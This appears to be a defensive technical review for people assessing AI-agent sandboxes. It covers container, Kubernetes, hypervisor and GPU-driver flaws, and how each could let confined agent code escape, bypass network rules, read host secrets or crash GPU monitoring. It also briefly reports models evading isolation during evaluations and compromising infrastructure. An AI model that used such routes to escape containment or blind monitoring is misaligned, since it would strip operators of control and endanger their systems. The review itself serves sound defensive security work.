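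None of the three escapes depended on memory corruption, so rewriting the toolkit in a memory-safe language would not have prevented them. In each case, privileged code trusted something the image's author controlled. Restricting what the confined program can do once it is running doesn't help much here, because the damage happens while the container is still being prepared.

This makes the choice of image important to a containment claim. If the operator builds the image from known sources and the agent only runs commands in a container that has already started, the agent has no direct way to trigger these flaws. An agent that can build images or start its own containers, as some coding agents do, has the access the flaws require. An agent that edits a Dockerfile for an automated system to build later may have it too. Wiz recommends first patching the machines that run untrusted or public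 images, and notes that a machine can be at risk even if it isn't reachable from the internet.

### Kubernetes and Ray

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods. Each machine in the cluster, or node, has an agent called the kubelet that starts and stops them. An escape from one container may give an attacker access to the kubelet, and CNCF warns that this would mean control of every other pod on the node and potentially of the whole cluster. If a training job or a service that holds passwords shares a node with the confined code, the operator is relying on the container boundary to protect it. Reserving separate nodes for confined workloads limits the damage from an escape but doesn't make one less likely.

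Many Kubernetes failures never get a CVE because the software is doing what the operator asked. A pod that runs in privileged mode or can write to the host's system files has very little confinement. By default, Kubernetes also gives each pod a credential for the cluster's control interface. The credential may carry almost no rights, but an operator can easily grant it more and forget. A reviewer should ask for the actual pod definition and the rights attached to its account, and check that the cluster rejects pods that request dangerous settings.

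Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs across many machines, is designed to run the code users submit, and its developers expect the operator to isolate the cluster. This led to a dispute over CVE-2023-48022, which has a severity score of 9.8 and concerns a job-submission interface that accepted work without authentication. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, objected that Ray was never intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. Whether or not this counts as a vulnerability, anyone who can reach the interface can run code on the cluster unless the operator has added authentication, including a confined agent if the network allows it to connect.

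### Serving and monitoring software

Arrangement B, in which the confined code has no GPU and the model runs on other machines, depends on the software that serves the model. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, a widely used example, receives requests over a network and passes them to models. If confined code can send requests to Triton, it can reach any flaw in how Triton handles them.

Triton needs frequent updates. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) lists vulnerabilities as of 18 August, and its *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) lists more as of 8 September, some of them in versions up to 26.06. Both notices give only the affected versions, so a reviewer must check NVIDIA's own bulletins to learn whether a flaw allows code execution or only a crash. In the meantime, a small gateway that accepts only short, well-formed text requests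 would limit what the confined code can send.

A flaw can have a high severity score without breaking isolation, as one in NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter does. This tool publishes each GPU's temperature, memory use, errors and other readings over the network. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, reports that the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, lets anyone who can reach the exporter's port exhaust its memory and crash it. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.2 and published a bulletin on 28 July 2026.

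Lava's researchers, who found the problem, scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026. They found more than 2,000 servers that published these readings without requiring a password, covering over 12,000 GPUs at nearly 300 organisations. About a quarter also exposed the debugging pages involved in the crash. The researchers first blamed careless operators, but then reproduced the behaviour with NVIDIA's unmodified official container.

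A crash of this kind leaves the operator unable to see what the GPUs are doing, though it doesn't let confined code out. That matters if the containment plan relies on somebody noticing unusual activity. The attack can also come from inside the cluster. Pods in a Kubernetes cluster can normally connect to one another unless the operator adds network rules, so a firewall at the edge of the cluster may not keep confined code away from a monitoring port inside it.

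Services that the sandbox is allowed to use deserve the same suspicion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

### OpenShell, a sandbox built for agents

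Some suppliers now sell or give away sandboxes designed for AI agents. NVIDIA describes its OpenShell sandbox as a "safe, private runtime for fleets of autonomous AI agents". It controls what agents can reach and manages their credentials. NVIDIA says more than 100 organisations use it, CBS News reports in *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents*.

On 25 August 2026, NVIDIA published 18 vulnerabilities in OpenShell and NemoClaw, which can run agents inside OpenShell. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) highlights two OpenShell flaws with scores of 9.9. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) classifies the first, a sandbox escape, as an uncontrolled search path. It closely resembles the fault in the Container Toolkit a year earlier.

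The other flaw, CVE-2026-65083, is in the interface that creates sandboxes. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) classifies it as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. Such a list lets through any harmful input it omits, which a list of permitted inputs would block. A reviewer should ask which kind of list a sandbox uses and whether agents can call the creation interface. Both flaws affect OpenShell versions up to 0.0.33, and by late September OpenShell had reached 0.1.2.

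The bulletin also included a way to bypass OpenShell's network rules on Linux, which NVIDIA rated high severity. If the sandbox is meant to keep an agent off the internet, a flaw like that can matter as much as an escape, even though the agent stays inside its container.

Two flaws in NemoClaw show more ways a sandbox can fail without an escape. In CVE-2026-24222, from April 2026, the set-up code did not properly restrict access to the host's environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.6 and lists disclosure of information as its only effect. CVE-2026-65105 affected the model server behind the sandbox. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo*, a malicious web page could reach that server and alter the model the agent was using.

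Software sold as a sandbox has no better claim to trust than the layers beneath it until someone independent has examined it.

### Sorting the flaws by effect

This table lists each flaw's score, its effect, and the access an attacker needs to exploit it. The runc scores use CVSS version 4.0, and the others use version 3.1.

| Flaw | Most serious effect | What an attacker needs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
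| runc, three flaws | Escape to the host | Control of a new container's mount settings | 7.3 each |
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23359 | Access to the host's files | A crafted image | 8.3 |
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | Escape to the host | A crafted image | 9.0 |
| OpenShell, CVE-2026-65093 | Escape from the sandbox | Low-level access | 9.9 |
| OpenShell, CVE-2026-65083 | Code execution and extra privileges | Low-level access to the creation interface | 9.9 |
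| NemoClaw, CVE-2026-24222 | Disclosure of host secrets | A way to feed text to the agent | 8.6 |
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | Code execution on the cluster | A reachable port | 9.8 |
| DCGM Exporter, CVE-2026-47483 | Crash of the monitoring service | A reachable port | 8.2 |

The runc flaws have the lowest scores in the table even though each allows a complete escape, so an operator who patched in order of score would fix the monitoring crash first. Sarai explains that the maintainers scored the flaws for runc itself and that the severity for Docker or Kubernetes would probably be much higher.

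The gap between the CVSS scores for the Container Toolkit escape (9.0) and the OpenShell escape (9.9) is just as misleading. Their CVSS vectors differ only in the attack vector metric, which is irrelevant to an agent already inside the sandbox.

### Choosing a container boundary

An operator who wants to keep using containers has three main options. Plain containers are the most convenient. gVisor puts its own kernel between the container and the host kernel. The operator can also run the container inside a virtual machine, and projects such as Kata Containers automate this by giving each pod its own small virtual machine.

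| Choice | What it removes from the host's trusted base | What still separates confined code from the host | Effect of adding a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | Nothing | The host kernel and the container's settings | Adds the toolkit and exposes the host's GPU driver |
| gVisor | runc, which gVisor replaces with its own runtime | gVisor's kernel, then a restricted process on the host kernel | Exposes the host's GPU driver again, for the requests gVisor passes on |
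| Container in a virtual machine | The container runtime, the toolkit and the guest kernel | The hypervisor and its emulated devices | With passthrough, keeps the driver in the guest but adds reliance on the IOMMU and the card's firmware |

gVisor greatly reduces the part of the host kernel that confined code can reach. That is a substantial gain for an agent that only needs a processor. It shrinks once the agent needs a GPU, because gVisor does not contain a GPU driver of its own. It forwards an approved set of requests to the host's driver, so confined code can reach any flaw in how the driver handles them. The operator may also still need NVIDIA's toolkit to prepare the container.

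A virtual machine offers better protection. An attacker who exploited the toolkit flaws would control the guest, endangering anything else in it, but would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. The benefit depends on how the operator divides the work, because only containers separate agents that share a virtual machine.

Passthrough also normally gives a whole GPU to one guest at a time, so operators may want to avoid it. If an operator runs GPU jobs in containers for that reason, as in *Steerability via constraints*, the reviewer should assess those jobs as plain containers, however strong the virtual machine is.

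According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends hypervisor isolation as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. Wiz also advises against relying on containers alone. For arrangement B, that advice is fairly easy to follow because it doesn't require passthrough. For arrangement A, a reasonable minimum is one virtual machine per agent, with an up-to-date toolkit inside it and an image the agent cannot change.

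## Checking the hypervisor and the host kernel

A virtual machine gives confined code its own kernel, so most kernel flaws damage only the guest. For example, Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a Linux flaw from 2026, let an ordinary process change the kernel's in-memory copies of files, which all the containers on a host share. E2B, which sells sandboxes for AI agents, says its sandboxes were not vulnerable, by design. E2B has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, because changes to a guest kernel's copy of a file affect nothing outside that guest.

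The guest still depends on code outside itself. In the second half of 2026, researchers published several ways for a guest to reach a Linux host through that code.

### What a guest can touch

Most of a guest's instructions run directly on the processor. When the guest does something the processor can't finish alone, such as starting up a device, the processor pauses the guest and hands control to the host. On Linux, control goes first to KVM, the part of the host kernel that manages the virtual processors and each guest's memory tables.

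The program that emulates the guest's disks and network cards, such as QEMU or Firecracker, runs as a process outside the host kernel. An attacker who took it over would have only that process's privileges, which the operator can restrict tightly or hardly at all.

The host's ordinary networking code delivers a guest's packets, and its storage code writes the guest's disk blocks. To save time, Linux can bypass the separate program and let a part of the kernel called vhost exchange data with the guest directly. All of this code handles input that the guest controls, though few people would call it a hypervisor.

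"The hypervisor" in a containment claim is therefore several components, and it is easy to blame the wrong one for a flaw. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that on 3 October 2026 the chief executive of the cloud company Vercel announced that a researcher had found a "KVM 0day". The flaw, PwnEscape, is in the host's networking code, not in KVM, according to AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), an advisory from a Linux distributor. On 22 October, Wallen's *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* still placed it in KVM. An operator who watched only for KVM fixes would have missed it.

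### What Firecracker removes and what it leaves

QEMU can emulate a very wide range of hardware, including devices that almost no server needs. DigitalOcean's *Update on CVE-2015-3456, aka the VENOM Security Vulnerability* (2015) warned its cloud customers about a flaw in the code for one such device, a floppy-disk controller.

Firecracker, which AWS wrote in Rust for short-lived workloads, gives the guest a network card, a disk, a channel to the host and little else. It has no floppy controller and doesn't use vhost, so the guest's device traffic goes through the Firecracker process before it reaches the host kernel. This design removes much old C code from the trusted computing base, and Rust prevents many memory errors in Firecracker's own code.

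| Component | With QEMU | With Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Processor virtualisation | KVM, in the host kernel | The same |
| Imitated devices | Many, depending on the configuration | A few |
| vhost | Common, for speed | Not used |
| Host networking and storage code | Exposed to guest data | Still exposed to guest data |

The first and last rows show why a minimal design can't settle the question. Firecracker relies on the same KVM as QEMU, and its guests' packets still reach the host's networking code. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment in tests with AI agents but that vulnerabilities remained.

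Firecracker's designers also left out GPU passthrough. That suits arrangement B, where the confined code has no GPU. Arrangement A usually requires QEMU or a similar program, plus the code that assigns physical devices to guests. If a supplier advertises both Firecracker and GPU access for confined code, the reviewer should ask how the confined code reaches the GPU.

### The Linux flaws of 2026

The table lists five flaws that researchers made public between July and November 2026.

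| Flaw | Faulty component | What an attacker needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape, CVE-2026-53359 | KVM on Intel and AMD | Root in the guest, nested virtualisation on | Updated kernels from July |
| Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561 | KVM | A guest that can run guests of its own | Linux 6.6.148, 6.12.101, 6.18.42, 7.1.6 |
| Vghost, CVE-2026-74580 | vhost | A guest with a virtual IOMMU and particular vhost settings | Released 3 August |
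| PwnEscape, CVE-2026-99999 | Host IPv4 networking | Control of a guest with a virtio network device | Partial fix in October |
| CVE-2026-99312 | KVM on AMD only | Root in the guest, nested virtualisation on | Updated kernels from 17 November |

The host's settings matter more than whether an attacker has root in the guest, which is easy to get. Anyone who rents a virtual machine normally has it, and many operators give it to agents so that the agents can install software.

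### Nested virtualisation

Nested virtualisation lets a guest run its own virtual machines. A developer might use it to test an operating system, and an operator might turn it on so that an agent can start virtual machines. KVM must then emulate the processor's virtualisation features and track two layers of address translation, which is difficult to get right.

Januscape was a use-after-free error, in which the kernel kept using memory it had already released. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, nested virtualisation makes KVM fall back on an older, software-based method of managing guest memory, and the error was in that code. The flaw could crash the host or, at worst, let a guest run commands as root on it. Lukoshko (2026), in *Januscape and Bad Epoll*, dates the faulty code to August 2010 and says nearly all cloud hosts were vulnerable. The second claim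 looks too broad, because a guest can exploit the flaw only if the host exposes nested virtualisation. Lukoshko also names a related flaw in KVM on Arm processors, ITScape (CVE-2026-46316), so switching processors would not have fully solved the problem.

The same flaw also endangered hosts with no virtual machines running. Programs create virtual machines through KVM by opening a device file, /dev/kvm. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux and related distributions, any local user can open that file by default and could exploit Januscape to become root. Containers don't normally have access to the file, but an operator who wants an agent to launch virtual machines has to provide it.

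CVE-2026-99312 left KVM with an outdated pointer to the table that confines a guest to its own memory. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers at Terra Security used a virtual machine rented from DigitalOcean to read about 127 GB of the server's memory, which on a shared server can include other customers' data. They tested writing only on their own server, which had no other customers, and changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory from the guest. Intel hosts don't have the flaw, and many of the providers the researchers surveyed had never turned on nested virtualisation for AMD.

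The severity scores for CVE-2026-99312 differ too widely to be much help. The Linux kernel's CVE team gave it 8.8. Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.6 on the basis that the flaw could only cause a denial of service. That is hard to reconcile with access to 127 GB of another party's memory. DigitalOcean treated the flaw as critical.

The flaw also came from a security fix. In 2022 a developer fixed a different problem in nested virtualisation but overlooked the pointer, and nobody noticed for almost four years. The maintainers' patch makes KVM reset the relevant state every time. They merged it on 2 November, about two weeks before fixed kernels shipped.

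Zapscape is also an error involving an outdated pointer. The Hacker News (2026) quotes its discoverer, Kim, as calling the published code "not a weaponized exploit that runs immediately" in cloud environments. An attacker would have had to adapt it to the particular host, which offers some reassurance to operators who patched in August but very little to those who still haven't.

Very few sandboxes need nested virtualisation, and turning it off would have blocked the guest attacks that exploit Januscape and CVE-2026-99312. If an operator has left it on, the reviewer should expect a reason.

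### Vghost and features that protect the guest

The Vghost vulnerability came from two individually reasonable changes. In 2017 developers added a small cache to vhost to avoid checking the same memory addresses repeatedly. In 2020 they moved another address check to a later stage, where the cache could cause the kernel to skip it. The kernel could then read or write outside the permitted region.

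The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) describes a flaw that let a host user who could open a vhost device file become root. A guest could also use it to make the host kernel write into the QEMU process running that guest, and then crash or take control of the process. The guest attack required the operator to have placed the guest's devices behind a virtual IOMMU, a software imitation of the hardware one, with vhost in a matching mode. Tencent's Zhuque Lab, which found the flaw, released the fix ten weeks before publishing the details.

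A guest that takes over QEMU has escaped the virtual machine but doesn't yet control the host. Its access to the host depends on the privileges of the QEMU process. If the operator runs QEMU as root, the guest has almost full control of the host.

A virtual IOMMU is a protective feature that lets the guest kernel restrict its own devices. AMD's SEV-SNP, a more elaborate one, encrypts a guest's memory and is meant to protect the guest even from the host. It also needs extra code in the host kernel to handle the guest's requests, and CVE-2026-53360 was a memory error in that code that a malicious guest could use against the host. Alsawaf (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, rates the fix as urgent for anyone running untrusted SEV-SNP guests. In AI containment the guest is the untrusted party, so a feature that protects it may not be worth the added risk to the host.

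### PwnEscape

PwnEscape needed no unusual setting. When a guest sends a network packet, it can leave the host to calculate the packet's checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors. The guest tells the host where in the packet the checksum belongs. The host kernel used that location without comparing it with the rest of the packet, so a false location could make the kernel overwrite information it had already checked. AlmaLinux traces the faulty code to changes in 2008 and 2010.

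*Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Paulos Yibelo, of the security firm pwn.ai, read host memory from a guest on Vercel's live service. Each packet could return about 32 bytes, and the guest could keep sending packets indefinitely. Yibelo also crashed hosts and ran code on them as root, but only on pwn.ai's own machines, which were set up to resemble Vercel's. Vercel said that no report showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data.

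Even the smaller, confirmed result matters for containment. Like Tracekit Box, Vercel's sandbox can keep passwords and keys on the host rather than in the virtual machine. That's a sensible design, but it protects them only if the guest can't read the host's memory.

The vulnerability scored 9.3. Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026) reproduces the kernel maintainers' vector string, which lists the attack as local, with no privileges required and a changed scope. An attacker only needs to control a guest, and confined code may already do so.

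The fix adds a check at five places in the networking code. The maintainers describe it as a "defence in depth measure" and say that fuller validation, at the point where packets enter the kernel, still needs more work. Operators therefore know when they install this fix that it is incomplete, which operators who installed the first Container Toolkit fix did not know. A reviewer can ask whether operators are watching for the fuller validation.

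### Vercel's challenge as a test

PwnEscape came out of one of the better public tests of an agent sandbox. Vercel (2026) ran the challenge from 18 August to 1 September 2026, offering up to $1 million in total and up to $50,000 per report. Vercel's sandbox runs customers' code in a container inside a Firecracker virtual machine, on physical servers rented from AWS.

The rules suited a containment review. Vercel assumed that the code was hostile, with root in the container and full control of the guest kernel. Researchers could try to reach the host, read or crash another customer's sandbox, or get past the network firewall, which runs on the host. Escaping the container into the guest didn't count, because Vercel doesn't rely on the container for security.

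Vercel paid only for attacks that researchers demonstrated on a running sandbox, not for flaws they had only spotted in the code. This makes each accepted finding reliable, but it also makes the absence of other reports weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure, since a researcher with a promising but unfinished idea on 1 September had little reason to submit it.

In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo writes that the team found the underlying weakness within three days and that Vercel's final tally contained one critical finding. Wallen reports a $50,000 payment for it. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that a separate flaw in the sandbox's network filter could let an agent send data outside its approved networks.

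One critical finding in two weeks suggests that Vercel's own engineering is fairly good. Yibelo's firm said the sandbox was hardened beyond normal industry standards and found no misconfiguration. The boundary still failed in code that Vercel didn't write and that many other companies use.

The faults behind PwnEscape, Januscape, Vghost and CVE-2026-99312 had been in Linux for roughly 18, 16, nine and four years respectively, although developers and security researchers had been examining the kernel all that time. Yibelo's team used an AI system with GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine, while people directed the work and checked the results. AI also found Vghost. The cluster of flaws found in 2026 is probably due more to better searching than to worse code. If so, more old flaws will turn up, and a clean record before mid-2026 is weak evidence that any component of this kind is secure.

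### VMware ESXi, Hyper-V and Xen

An operator might respond by choosing a different hypervisor. VMware's ESXi has its own kernel and doesn't use Linux's KVM or networking code, so none of the five flaws in the table applies to it. Microsoft's Hyper-V and the open-source Xen each put a fairly small hypervisor beneath a privileged virtual machine, which usually holds the drivers and serves the other guests. An attacker who took over that privileged machine would gain most of the access that comes with controlling a Linux host kernel.

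These designs have had serious flaws too. Attackers were already exploiting three flaws in ESXi when VMware's owner, Broadcom, fixed them in March 2025. VENOM affected Xen because Xen can use QEMU to imitate devices. Contests also test some of these products. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists ESXi among the targets for the event's last day.

None of this supports ranking the hypervisors. Anyone can read the source code of Linux and Xen or have an AI model search it, while outsiders examining ESXi or Hyper-V mostly have to work from the compiled program. A reviewer of a closed hypervisor therefore has to rely more on the supplier's bulletins and any independent audit the supplier will share.

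### Leaks through speculative execution

A guest can sometimes learn the host's secrets even if the hypervisor's code is correct. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its caches, where another program can sometimes read them through a timing channel.

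In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape (CVE-2025-40300), an attack that let code in a guest extract data from QEMU's memory on the host by influencing the branch predictions the processor made while running QEMU. It worked on several generations of AMD processors and some older Intel ones. Linux now clears the stored predictions before control passes from a guest to a program like QEMU.

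Protections of this kind can also fail. Safe RET is an AMD protection against an earlier leak, and in August 2026 DigitalOcean patched a problem with it on all its AMD servers (DigitalOcean, 2026). According to Lisko's *Patching at Fleet Scale, Twice*, the problem could disclose information across privilege boundaries.

These leaks let an attacker read but not write, which makes them less serious than an escape. They are harder to rule out because the fix may involve the processor's internal code, the kernel and a setting that slows the machine somewhat. Operators sometimes turn such protections off to make servers faster. A short device list doesn't help against these leaks. Reserving whole processor cores for each guest helps with leaks between neighbouring guests, but not with leaks from the host software that serves the guest on those cores. Linux lists known processor weaknesses and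 the protection active for each, and a reviewer can ask to see this list from a production host.

### What a reviewer should ask for

The reviewer should take the device list from a running guest, because a product's documentation describes the devices a guest could have, which may differ from those this guest has. Each device on the list needs a purpose. The reviewer should also find out which program emulates the devices, what rights that program has on the host, and whether vhost and a virtual IOMMU are in use. Access to the device files for KVM and vhost is also worth checking, because in Tencent's tests of Vghost, any local user could open the vhost file on four of the five Linux distributions.

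A kernel version number can make a host look vulnerable when it isn't because, as Red Hat cautions, distributors often add a fix to an older kernel without adopting the new upstream version number. Comparing the exact package version with the distributor's advisory shows whether the package includes the fix. The operator should also confirm that the host has restarted since the update or received the fix as a live patch, because installing a new kernel package doesn't replace the running kernel.

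To check nested virtualisation, the reviewer needs the host's setting and evidence that guests can't see the feature. A written policy isn't enough if one group of servers has an exception for developers.

Time to patch is easiest to judge from dates, so the operator should be able to say when each host received the fixes for Januscape and PwnEscape. A general promise to patch quickly isn't very informative, as Januscape shows. The maintainers had repaired the code by the middle of June, but when the flaw and a working exploit became public on 6 July, AlmaLinux had fixed kernels only in testing. According to Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026), Talos Linux, a distribution for Kubernetes servers, had no fixed image that day. Operators could turn off nested virtualisation as a stopgap, but not in every set-up. DigitalOcean, by contrast, could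 patch most of its running servers without restarting them. The operator should therefore also be able to say what it does when no patch is available, including who has the authority to stop the confined workloads.

Automated sorting of flaws can hide the same gap. Alsawaf, a kernel engineer at the Linux distributor CIQ, used Anthropic's Claude models to sort all 481 Linux kernel CVEs published in the first three weeks of July, for about $192. None appeared to be an industry-wide emergency. The results listed Januscape among the many flaws that didn't need urgent patching, because a fix already existed upstream. But that fix doesn't protect a host that hasn't installed it.

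The reviewer should also check whether two nested boundaries depend on the same host kernel. Suppliers often describe several layers of defence, such as a Firecracker virtual machine whose host process runs in a restricted container. These layers help against a flaw in Firecracker, but they count as only one against a flaw like PwnEscape, because the host kernel enforces both and an attacker who controls it can bypass both. The Nitro Isolation Engine instead removes the host software's access to guest memory.

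If one virtual machine runs inside another, confined code has to get past two kernels to escape. But if both kernels are the same version of Linux, they probably have the same flaws, and the outer host has to turn on nested virtualisation. Running the confined code on a separate physical machine avoids nested virtualisation but needs more hardware.

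## Checking GPU drivers and GPU sharing

A separate physical machine keeps confined code away from other people's guests, but if the code needs a GPU, the machine also needs a GPU driver. On Linux, much of that driver runs inside the kernel. NVIDIA calls its GPU driver a display driver, even for data-centre cards with no monitor attached. On 30 September 2026, it published 98 flaws in its display drivers for Windows and Linux.

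### From a GPU program to the hardware

A GPU program starts as an ordinary process that uses a library from the GPU's manufacturer, such as NVIDIA's CUDA driver library. To get memory on the card, the library opens a device file and sends requests to the kernel driver through the ioctl system call. The kernel driver checks each request and sets up the card's page tables, which determine what memory the program can reach. It also gives the process a queue for commands.

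After this set-up, the kernel handles little of the traffic. The process writes commands into the queue and signals the card, which fetches them. This is fast because the process doesn't need a system call for each piece of work. But no software on the host inspects the commands, so the operator relies on the card and its page tables to keep one program out of another's memory.

The CUDA library isn't a security boundary, because confined code can bypass it and send its own requests to the driver. A supplier who offers only a restricted version of CUDA or PyTorch therefore hasn't limited which requests the code can send. Linux's usual system-call filter, seccomp, doesn't help much either. It can filter ioctl calls by request number, but it can't read the data that a request points to. NVIDIA's driver uses a few request numbers for many different operations, and that data specifies which operation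 to perform. gVisor can be more selective because it reads the data before forwarding a request.

### The open and closed parts of NVIDIA's driver

NVIDIA has published source code for its Linux kernel modules since 2022. The open modules support cards from the Turing generation (2018) onwards, and NVIDIA's newest data-centre cards require them. Most of the remaining software is closed source.

| Component | Source code | What a flaw endangers |
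|---|---|---|
| CUDA driver library | Closed | Mainly the process that uses it |
| Kernel modules | Open, for Turing and later | The kernel that loads them |
| GPU firmware | Closed | The card and any main memory the IOMMU lets it reach |
| Virtual GPU Manager | Largely closed | The host and its other guests |

The closed CUDA library matters least for containment because it runs with the confined process's own rights, so code that took over the library would gain no new rights. The firmware is a more serious gap. On cards that use the open modules, a small processor inside the card does much of the management work the kernel driver used to do. Some of the code an auditor would most like to read is therefore in a signed firmware file that only NVIDIA can build.

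Open source still helps a reviewer. An operator can compile the kernel modules and check that the server is running that build. Anyone can search the code for flaws or compare two releases to see what a fix changed. Attackers can make the same comparison, which leaves operators less time to install the fix. NVIDIA publishes a snapshot of the code for each driver version without the daily development history, so readers can see what changed but often not why. An operator who cites the published code as assurance still has to name someone who has audited it.

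### The bulletins of January, May and September 2026

NVIDIA announces driver flaws in batches. Its bulletin index, published in 2025, lists eight CVEs for the October 2024 driver bulletin. The number per bulletin was about the same at the start of 2026, then rose sharply.

| | 28 January | 19 May | 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 5 | 14 or 15 | 114 |
| Severity | Mostly high | Mostly high, the worst 8.8 | 1 critical (9.9), 76 high, 37 medium |
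| Types of flaw reported | Use-after-free, integer overflow | Use-after-free, race condition, leaked locks, insecure default | Out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free, integer overflow, null-pointer dereference, type confusion, faulty access control |

Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists the identifiers of the five January vulnerabilities. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA security bulletin for January 2026 reveals new GPU driver security issues* (2026) reports that only one of them affected desktop Linux and two affected Windows. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2026) shows that NVIDIA's bulletin also covered audio drivers and vGPU software, which divides a GPU among virtual machines.

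TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports 14 flaws for May, while Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) reports 15. The worst was CVE-2026-24187, a use-after-free error in the Linux driver that could let an attacker run code and gain extra privileges.

Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) splits the 114 September flaws into 98 in the display driver and 16 in vGPU software. Of the driver flaws, some of which are in firmware, 63 are high severity and 35 are medium. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives the severity totals for the whole bulletin and places the one critical flaw, CVE-2026-47574, in the vGPU manager for Linux. Subtracting the driver flaws from those totals leaves one critical, 13 high and two medium flaws in the vGPU software, which had fewer flaws than the driver but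 more severe ones on average.

Most of the named types are memory errors, unlike the flaws behind the Container Toolkit escapes, so a memory-safe language could largely prevent them.

These totals overstate the number of flaws that matter to any one sandbox. A Linux server doesn't run the Windows driver, and a server without vGPU software has no vGPU manager to attack. In May, OSG (2026), which supports shared research computing in the United States, told its security contacts that the Linux driver flaws seemed the most relevant to them.

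### "Local" flaws on an isolated machine

Cybersecurity Help gave all 15 of the May flaws its lowest severity rating, although NVIDIA scored one of them 8.8. Cybersecurity Help lists local access as the way to exploit them, which probably explains much of the difference.

In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company with GPU servers at an air-gapped financial customer asked whether it had to patch, given that the worst flaw required local access. The question is fair if everyone with an account on those servers is trusted, but in arrangement C the confined code is itself a local user, and the air gap doesn't stop it from reaching the driver.

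Under CVSS 3.1, a local flaw can score above 8.4 only if the analyst marks its scope as changed, so the 8.8 score also shows that NVIDIA expected harm beyond the vulnerable component.

Updating the driver normally means stopping every GPU job on the machine, and in arrangement C somebody also has to carry the update across the gap. Both can cause delays, so a reviewer should ask when each isolated machine received the May and September fixes. A scanner's report may not be enough to confirm that the flaws are fixed. Tenable says its check for the vGPU manager relies on the version number the software reports and doesn't test for the flaws.

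### Why the count jumped to 114

NVIDIA probably didn't introduce some 100 new flaws between May and September. The September release included a driver for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, which include the Tesla V100, a card once common in machine learning. Gizchina's *NVIDIA Delivers Massive Security Patch for Older Graphics Cards* (2026) reports that these cards now get only occasional security fixes instead of regular driver updates. Because their driver gets so little new code, its flaws are probably old. The article also says that this driver, a Windows package, fixed all 114 flaws, which can't be right because the critical flaw is in Linux software.

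NVIDIA may have changed what it reports. The September bulletin has 76 high-severity flaws, at least five times as many as the May bulletin could have contained. Giving CVEs to trivial flaws alone would not explain this, because most of the increase would then have been in the lower severity grades. A decision to publish serious flaws that NVIDIA's own staff had found, and that it would once have fixed quietly, could explain the increase. NVIDIA does publish some internal findings. It credited its own staff with all three flaws in an August bulletin on its network operating systems, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026).

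More searching is probably the best explanation, because other software saw a similar rise at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* attributes the kernel's growing total to people using AI to find bugs, and TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman charted a steep increase in CVEs. The kernel project and NVIDIA assign CVE identifiers separately, so a change in NVIDIA's reporting can't account for both increases. A large customer could ask NVIDIA who found each flaw and when the faulty code entered the driver. The answers would show how much of the jump came from searching.

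If searching is the main cause, many of the September flaws were already in the driver in January, when NVIDIA's bulletin listed five.

### Passthrough, vGPU and MIG

An operator can give a virtual machine a whole GPU or part of one. The choice determines which of these flaws confined code can reach.

With passthrough, the driver runs in the guest, so most of the September driver flaws matter much less to the host, though the firmware flaws still matter. The host needs only the code that assigns the device, which on Linux is the VFIO framework, and any hypervisor code that emulates the card's configuration.

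NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several guests share a card. It presents each guest's driver with what looks like a smaller GPU with a fixed amount of memory. For many management tasks, the driver sends messages to the Virtual GPU Manager on the host, which must interpret them. This puts a large piece of NVIDIA's software back on the host, where confined code in any guest can send it input.

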